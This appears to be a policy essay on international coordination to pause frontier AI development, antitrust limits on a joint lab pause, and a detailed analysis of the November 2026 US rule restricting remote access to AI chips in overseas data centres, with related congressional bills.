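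MIRI, whose researchers criticised MAIM, has drafted the full text of a much stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop work towards superintelligence until people could build it safely. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, and keep large groups of chips in monitored facilities. If members found credible evidence that anyone was breaking the limits to build superintelligence, they would normally start with pressure such as trade restrictions. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or attack its facilities.

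Members could take these steps against countries that had never signed. Coercion would probably begin with the trade restrictions, well before any attack. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence, so they face the same legal difficulty as supporters of MAIM. They also acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might reveal secrets, and that the agreement would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they judge that racing to superintelligence would be worse.

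An international body could enforce compliance much more easily if it controlled the licenses that chips need to keep working. If governments jointly signed the license renewals, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, the body would not have to find or seize hidden clusters. A non-member that had bought licensed chips would lose the use of them at the next renewal. The body could not disable chips that a non-member had bought unlocked or made itself, so members would again have to rely on trade restrictions and threats.

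The United Nations Security Council could legally bind countries that stay outside an agreement, because all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. In 2004 it used this power to require every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. It could impose limits on AI in a similar way, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto the limits or their later enforcement. This route would therefore work best against countries with the least capacity to build frontier AI.

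### Coercive cooperation

In *Coercive Cooperation* (AI Prospects), Eric Drexler argues that one power might press another towards an arrangement that leaves both better off, rather than towards a concession. He thinks advanced AI could design and build defences good enough to make conquest impractical, and inspection systems that prove weapons are defensive without exposing every secret. He suggests that governments keep racing because they do not believe such an arrangement is possible, because their institutions exist to win, or because they expect the other side to cheat.

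Drexler illustrates the choice with these payoffs, in which A's result comes first:

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | 100, −100 | ±100, ±100 |

The last cell is a gamble in which either side might win everything or lose everything. If B thinks it would win with probability p, the race is worth

100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

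to B. This is less than the 95 available from cooperation unless B is more than 97.5 per cent sure of winning. On Drexler's figures, almost any government would gain if somebody pushed it out of the race.

Cooperation would still need inspections, because B could gain 5 points by secretly seeking domination while A cooperated. But even weak inspections would be enough. Suppose they detect cheating with probability q, after which both sides return to an even race worth zero on average. Cheating is then worth 100(1 − q), so B does better by cooperating once q exceeds 5 per cent.

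These results depend on Drexler's assumption that victory is hardly better than cooperation. He concedes in a footnote that the small difference may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or recovering sacred territory. Suppose B values victory at 300 and defeat at −100, and values the proposed agreement at only 20 because it would preserve A's lead in chips. An even race is now worth

0.5 × 300 − 0.5 × 100 = 100

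to B, so B prefers to race. If A imposes sanctions that cost B 100 points for as long as it races, the race falls to zero and B signs. B has improved on the situation that A created, but it is 80 points worse off than before the sanctions.

The agreement has to be compared with the best alternative B had before A applied the pressure. Otherwise any demand, even a robber's, would count as mutually beneficial if the threat behind it were severe enough. Drexler's claim therefore holds only where B, by its own values, would prefer the agreement to that earlier alternative if it understood both.

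Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from Schelling. When A warns B, it describes what is likely to happen anyway, for instance that an AI race may destroy both countries. A threat adds a punishment that A would otherwise have no reason to carry out. A sincere warning passes the test more easily because it informs B's choice without making any option worse, and B can check A's reasoning, which is why Drexler wants the analysis to be public. He accepts that governments will also use threats.

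His argument about refusal is less convincing. He writes that if B understands that mutual security is possible and still rejects it, B may be signalling hostile intent, and A's further military preparations would be a natural response. But B might doubt the inspections or object to its share of the benefits. A government that treats every refusal as hostility will mistake honest disagreement for a threat, and its preparations may convince B that it was right to refuse.

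### Antitrust and the joint pause

American companies that agreed to pause together might be breaking the law even if nobody had pressured them to. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act also forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat some kinds as automatically illegal, without considering any justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example. A court may see a joint pause as this kind of agreement, because rivals would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

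A company that pauses alone runs little risk under this rule because it has made no agreement with its competitors, but the pause achieves little if they continue development.

Felstead examines the problem using a scheme that Alaga and Schuett designed for AI developers in *Coordinated pausing*. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety conditions. A formal contract to do this carries the greatest legal risk. Each developer could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor. This would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

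Inspections, notices and penalties would help rivals trust each other's commitment to a pause, but they would also make the pause easier to challenge, because the documents would be evidence of exactly what the companies had agreed. An appeal to safety might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's claim that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger the public, because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is beneficial. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient given catastrophic risk, but a company would have to spend years in litigation to find out, and might have to pay triple damages.

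An agreement to limit output raises a different antitrust problem from an agreement to shut out a rival. If three laboratories agree only to stop their own training, a fourth can keep going and may gain customers, so the pause may fail. If they also agree to deny the fourth cloud services or model access until it joins, they are organising a boycott, and the pause looks much more like a cartel.

In September the New York State Assembly (2026) nevertheless published a call for the laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The call gives companies political support, but it does not protect them from federal antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Felstead thinks new guidance from the antitrust agencies would help, though the cleanest solution would be for Congress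 to require developers to stop at specified thresholds. Companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement, and the law would also bind any company that had refused to join.

### Forcing the holdout

The main argument for forcing holdouts to comply is that they put other people at risk without their consent. Refusing to sign an agreement with the towns downstream does not entitle a factory owner to keep poisoning their river, and a laboratory that might lose control of a superintelligence endangers far more people. If all other developers stop, the holdout may also be rewarded for refusing by gaining their staff and customers.

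How strong this argument is depends on how the danger is spread. Suppose ten developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98^10,

or about 18 per cent. If nine stop, the risk falls to 2 per cent. Most of the benefit has arrived without coercion, and a strike that carries a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war would make the world more dangerous. But if the last developer takes over the others' business, cuts corners and has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, leaving it alone wastes most of what the others gave up. Somebody who wants to coerce a holdout therefore needs an estimate of the remaining risk, as well as of the total risk from AI.

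The main objection is that the people who would set the limits are also competing in the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also disputes Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Supervisors can change what a bank does because a government can punish it, but evaluators invited in by a company have no such power, so the company still judges its own conduct.

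Amodei wants laws because he thinks no one should rely entirely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. A legislature or an international body could reduce the conflict of interest by applying the same tests to every developer, including those that helped write the rules. But equal rules can still favour the leading developer. If every laboratory has to stop improving its models on the same day, the one with the best model keeps its customers and its lead, even if a rival was about to overtake it.

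For the same reason, China would have difficulty seeing Amodei's third step as an equal bargain while export controls remained. Amodei can reply that if China were sold chips in return for a promise and then broke it, China would still have the chips. Chinese negotiators could answer that a country gains little by signing if it accepts inspections and still cannot buy chips. Belfield's agreement would reward certified countries with access to chips, while MIRI's would require the United States to give up its lead. Either would give China a better reason to agree than talks that preserved the American advantage.

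## November and December 2026: limits on renting computing power abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them. As the United States tightened its export controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China. Many others stayed in local data centres, and Chinese customers used them over the internet.

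The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts renting computing power abroad. It is meant to make it harder for companies from China and other embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, so "SI semiconductors" are AI chips.

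The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule but did not write it. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with the drafting. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

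Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed. But Jensen Huang had resigned only days earlier, which is too little time to draft 132 pages of export law. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing, but probably not much of its content.

### Who needs a licence

The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It requires a licence when four things are true:

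1. Somebody exports advanced AI chips or servers, sends them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
2. That person knows that they are going to a data centre that rents out computing power, or will do so.
3. The data centre gives certain customers access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", which is the total processing performance of all the chips involved.
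4. Those customers have their headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, or their ultimate parent company does. The embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran.

"Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. A chip seller has to find out how the data centre's operator checks its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. If the operator will not or cannot answer, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

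Through these checks, Nvidia will also learn more about who rents computing power and from whom. It has invested in some cloud companies that compete with others it supplies, so those other companies may not want to tell it who their customers are.

Like Anthropic's ownership rule, the test of where the ultimate parent has its headquarters follows a chain of holding companies to the top. A London firm is probably not covered if Shenzhen investors own 30 per cent of it and nobody in China controls it. But sellers have to check ownership as well as headquarters, because the bureau expects some companies to reorganise to try to escape the rule.

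Using an intermediary does not avoid the rule either. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the bureau's introduction to the rule extends it to a customer from an unrestricted country who trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or who provides models to one. A French laboratory that rents chips in Norway and sells access to its model in Shanghai might therefore create a licensing problem for its Norwegian provider. The limit on renting chips would then also restrict the sale of AI services, much like the cutoffs that American laboratories imposed on their own customers.

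### Adding up linked data centres

A customer cannot stay under the limit by spreading its work over several connected sites, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together. These are sites with physical or digital connections that let them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Many large cloud companies operate this way.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not clearly settle whether an operator has to add up the computing power it rents to separate customers. Suppose 20 unconnected Chinese-owned games studios each rent 40 H100s from the same operator. Each studio has access to about 630,000 TPP, far below the limit, but together they have about 12.7 million, which is above it. A cautious operator will count the combined total, and may then turn away the twentieth studio because of the other 19.

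The opposite problem arises when one customer uses many operators. A Chinese laboratory could rent 700 H100s from each of ten companies, and each company would see only its own share. To train one model on all 7,000, the laboratory would have to connect them, and the bureau might then consider them linked. But any of the ten companies would find the connection hard to notice if the laboratory used a method that synchronises distant groups of chips only occasionally, like the one used to train INTELLECT-1.

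### How far below the frontier the limit sits

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

National Law Review gives similar figures for newer hardware. An operator would exceed the threshold with 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or with five of its GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let a customer order more than twice as much each year without a licence.

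Frontier clusters are far larger. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI opened a cluster with 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times the limit. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need over ten years to do 10^26 operations, the threshold at which American developers briefly had to report a training run. Training GPT-4, a 2023 model, would take them about two years.

Companies can still do useful work under the limit. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours, which 760 chips could supply in about five months. TPP measures speed rather than total work, so a company could rent 750 H100s for ten years without exceeding the limit but would exceed it by renting 1,000 for a weekend. A rule aimed only at large training runs would limit the total number of operations instead.

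The bureau could defend the low limit as a precaution against laboratories splitting their rentals among operators. A laboratory that wanted 20,000 H100s would need at least 27 separate operators to keep each rental below the limit, but only three if the limit were ten times higher.

However, a low limit also affects companies that don't train models. Chips that run a finished model count the same as chips that train one. A Chinese company could need more than 760 H100s just to run a popular translation service in Indonesia, and a Chinese drug company could need as many to simulate molecules. Neither is close to building a frontier model, but the companies renting them the chips would need licences.

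If the purpose were to stop a runaway superintelligence, the government would have little reason to supervise clusters so far below frontier scale, at least with current training methods. The limit makes more sense as part of the older policy of keeping the largest possible lead over China.

### A chip can stay in its rack and still be transferred

Earlier export controls mostly applied when a chip changed hands or crossed a border. Under the new section, changing what an installed chip does can count as a transfer too.

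Suppose a Norwegian operator bought 3,000 H100s in 2024 and has rented them to European companies since. In 2027 it agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese carmaker. Nobody moves or sells the chips, but the bureau treats the change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within Norway, so the operator needs an American licence. This applies even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in importing them. Putting the chips in a Norwegian-made server would not exempt the operator, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply if someone in the supply chain knows of the restricted use.

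From now on, buyers will at least know about this condition when they buy chips, because sellers who ship without a licence must tell them that a later change of use may need one. The Norwegian operator had no such notice in 2024. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that whoever makes the change has to apply for the licence.

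Data centres that already provide restricted customers with a "significant" volume of computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. Applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant" here, although WilmerHale thinks the bureau probably means the 12 million limit.

Ninety days is long enough to finish a fairly large training run. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 2,000 H100s would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in that time, nearly twice as many as V3's training required. A customer that expects to lose its chips in February has a strong incentive to use them heavily until then.

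### Withholding or disabling?

The rule is a form of withholding when it applies to a Chinese company that has not yet rented any computing power. Existing arrangements are harder to classify, such as a Malaysian operator already running 2,000 H100s for a laboratory in Beijing.

The operator will lose a group of customers, perhaps its best ones, but its chips will run as well on 18 February as they did the day before. No lock will slow them, and the operator can rent them to somebody else. The laboratory will lose computing power that it was using under contract, possibly in the middle of a training run. If disabling means stopping something another party already has, then ending this rental disables the laboratory's project, even though the laboratory never owned the chips. The damage is limited because the laboratory can copy its half-trained model and continue elsewhere, on fewer or worse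 chips.

The United States cannot switch off the chips itself, so it has to persuade their operators to comply. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators that continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions". The United States is threatening to withhold new chips to control how operators use the ones they already have. The threat works because a cloud company that cannot buy new chips will soon have little to sell. Truman put the same kind of pressure on the French army in 1945.

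The measure uses withholding and coercion against the operator, and in effect disables the customer. It is still milder than offline licensing, because an operator that thinks the bureau is wrong can refuse, keep its customer and accept the consequences. Under the startup lock that Bill Foster has proposed, the chips themselves would stop working, so the operator would not have that choice.

It is also unclear what law an operator would break by carrying on unchanged. Section 744.24 prohibits transfers, and an operator that does in March what it did in October has not obviously transferred anything. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. Operators may therefore comply mainly because of the threat about future exports.

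### Renting was lawful, or seemed to be

Existing operators' complaint depends on what they were entitled to expect. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the earlier position to January 2009, when the bureau advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules. The bureau confirmed that advice in 2014. A cloud company rents out the use of a machine without sending the customer the machine.

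The bureau now argues that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. A rule from October of that year requires a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company headquartered in China. The bureau reads this as covering chips in another country if such a company buys them, or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It says companies that have broken this older requirement "should" report themselves.

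The two tests cover different operators. A data centre with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 to a Chinese company is below the new limit but fails the older test, because the customer uses 60 per cent of its capacity. One with 100,000 H100s exceeds the new limit once it rents out 0.8 per cent of its chips, a share far too small to fail the older test.

Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past rentals contestable, with good reason. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing power, and the bureau had given the opposite advice about cloud services for years. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the export-control law to remote access, which suggests it doubted that existing law went that far. The bureau can answer that a company that builds a data centre for one Chinese customer has plainly obtained the chips for that customer. This argument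 is convincing for a purpose-built site, but much less so for a general cloud company whose largest tenant happened to be Chinese.

An operator that confesses may receive a lighter penalty, but it gives up the chance to argue that it did nothing wrong. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's guide, advises companies to speak to a lawyer before confessing.

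### Case-by-case review and the exemption for recommendations

Officials will review applications under section 744.24 case by case. They still refuse direct sales to Chinese companies by default, except for some less powerful chips. So on paper, a Chinese company has a better chance of renting a top American chip than of buying one. This fits the fact that rented chips stay where the United States can put pressure on their owner.

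Case-by-case review can be fairer than a ban, because an official can approve the drug company and refuse a military supplier. But it also lets officials favour an operator whose government has been helpful on some other matter. The bureau can extend the requirement by letter, telling an individual company that it needs a licence for particular customers or destinations.

The rule exempts computing power that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content. Online shops and social media companies depend on these systems, and the government does not regard them as the same kind of threat. The exemption does not cover anything that generates text, images, software or other new content. The exporter must report exempt arrangements to the bureau.

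This is one of the few places where the controls depend on how a chip is used instead of how fast it is. That is hard to enforce. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, builds both recommendation systems and general-purpose language models, and it could use the same chips to rank videos and to train a language model. The operator would have to monitor ByteDance closely or trust what it says about how it uses the chips.

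The rule also contradicts itself on operators serving recommender systems. Katten points out that the rule's introduction lets them continue for 90 days and then requires a licence, but the regulation itself exempts them.

### Five countries, and an advantage for American companies

Advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now generally need a licence, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The main exception is for American companies. The bureau says these countries present an unusually high risk of diversion. When it reviews applications, it will consider American security, the quality of the country's own export controls and how well it cooperates on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

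Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The bureau probably imposed that requirement in 2023 and has now restored it, since the new rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and brings back several older licence requirements.

Companies with headquarters in the United States do not need these licences if their suppliers send the bureau a monthly report on what they shipped and to whom. A Malaysian cloud company that wants 500 chips has to wait for Washington to approve a licence, while Microsoft can install 5,000 nearby and its supplier reports them afterwards. As under the Chip Security Act, the easier treatment has a security reason, but it also gives American companies a considerable commercial advantage.

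Section 744.24 applies to American companies when they operate abroad, but it does not cover chips installed in the United States because, as National Law Review explains, those chips have not been exported. A provider may need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company, but this rule would not require one for renting it 10,000 in Virginia.

That difference is hard to justify if the danger is what a Chinese company might train. The government may not know who the customers of a data centre in Virginia are, because it never adopted the 2024 proposal to make American cloud companies check their foreign customers' identities. That weakens one defence officials could offer, which is that they can watch a data centre there and cut off a customer within hours. As written, the rule gives Chinese customers a reason to move from Asian operators to American ones.

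A related rule restricts chip designers. Chinese firms could also obtain computing power by designing their own chips and having a foreign foundry make them, so the rule gives foundries fewer ways to show that an unfamiliar customer's chip falls outside the controls. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel, who cannot qualify as "authorised" and need to have the bureau's individual approval already. An Israeli start-up with no Chinese customers could therefore lose access to a foundry in Taiwan.

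### What governments and companies can do about it

The bureau also put pressure on the governments that host the data centres. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. It may also blacklist the companies involved. Import restrictions would hurt exporters of goods such as furniture or palm oil. On Wertheimer's test, threatening such restrictions looks more coercive than refusing to sell chips, because it puts unrelated trade at risk.

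Before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister had announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Years of American complaints about smuggling may have prompted that decision. The disclosures would help Malaysia answer a charge of tolerating evasion. Officials would learn where the chips are and how heavily they are used, but not who has rented them.

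Singapore and Malaysia want American chips and Chinese business, and the rule makes it harder to have both. Suppose an operator there earns 5 per cent of its profit from Chinese customers and would lose its whole business without new chips. It does better to drop those customers if it thinks keeping them carries more than a 5 per cent chance of a cutoff. Some operators will therefore refuse Chinese customers whom the rule allows, including those far below the limit.

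The law firm Katten recommends contracts that bar restricted companies from using or reselling the computing power, and that let the operator inspect, suspend or cut off a customer. It gives similar advice to banks that lend to data centres. Once those terms are standard, much of the trade might not return even if a later government loosened the rule.

On 30 November, Nvidia decided to make its tracking software compulsory for some overseas cloud companies, but this meets only part of the new duties. The software can confirm that a chip is still in Johor, while section 744.24 also requires the seller to ask who is using the chip. Companies have to comply now, though they can send the bureau comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that they focus on the limit and how linked sites are counted.

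The rule closes Chinese developers' easiest lawful way around the chip controls. They can still rent smaller amounts of computing power, apply for licences through the companies they rent from, rent in the United States or use Chinese chips. If Justin Lin was right that his team at Alibaba was short of computing power for research, losing overseas clusters will make that shortage worse. The rule will also bring Huawei more customers, as earlier controls did.

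### The bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give the present rule a firmer legal basis by settling much of the argument about the bureau's authority. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it has not become law. It would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to controlled technology through cloud services. Because that power would not depend on anyone exporting a chip, it could also cover data centres in the United States, such as those in Virginia, which would close the present rule's oddest gap. The Act would also make it easier for a later government to restrict smaller rentals, or software that people use over the internet.

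Three other bills have been part of the debate over the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and presidents rarely veto. One is the Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to include. It would add location checks to the new rule's checks on customers. With both, the bureau would know where a chip is and who rents it, which is most of what an official would need to decide whom to cut off. The Act would mainly bind exporters and their foreign customers, including those in allied countries.

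The AI Overwatch Act would mostly restrain the American president. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more capable version of the H100. The Act would give Congress 30 days to review, and possibly block, a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China or another adversary, much as it already can with large arms sales. It would leave allies largely unaffected.

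The Match Act is the one most clearly designed to compel allies. It would give allied governments a deadline to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China, which still buys them from ASML in the Netherlands and from Japanese companies. If those governments missed the deadline, the United States would use the foreign direct product rule to apply its own limits to their companies.

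Supporters can argue that controls not covering Dutch or Japanese companies mainly hurt American manufacturers, who lose sales while China gets the machines anyway. This is a fair point about effectiveness, but it doesn't answer the allies' complaint. The Dutch government would have to choose between imposing a limit itself and having Washington impose it on ASML, so its agreement would be weak evidence that it thought the limit was wise.

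Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. The remote-access rule does not depend on the bills, so operators will still need their licences by 17 February unless the bureau changes the rule or a court intervenes.
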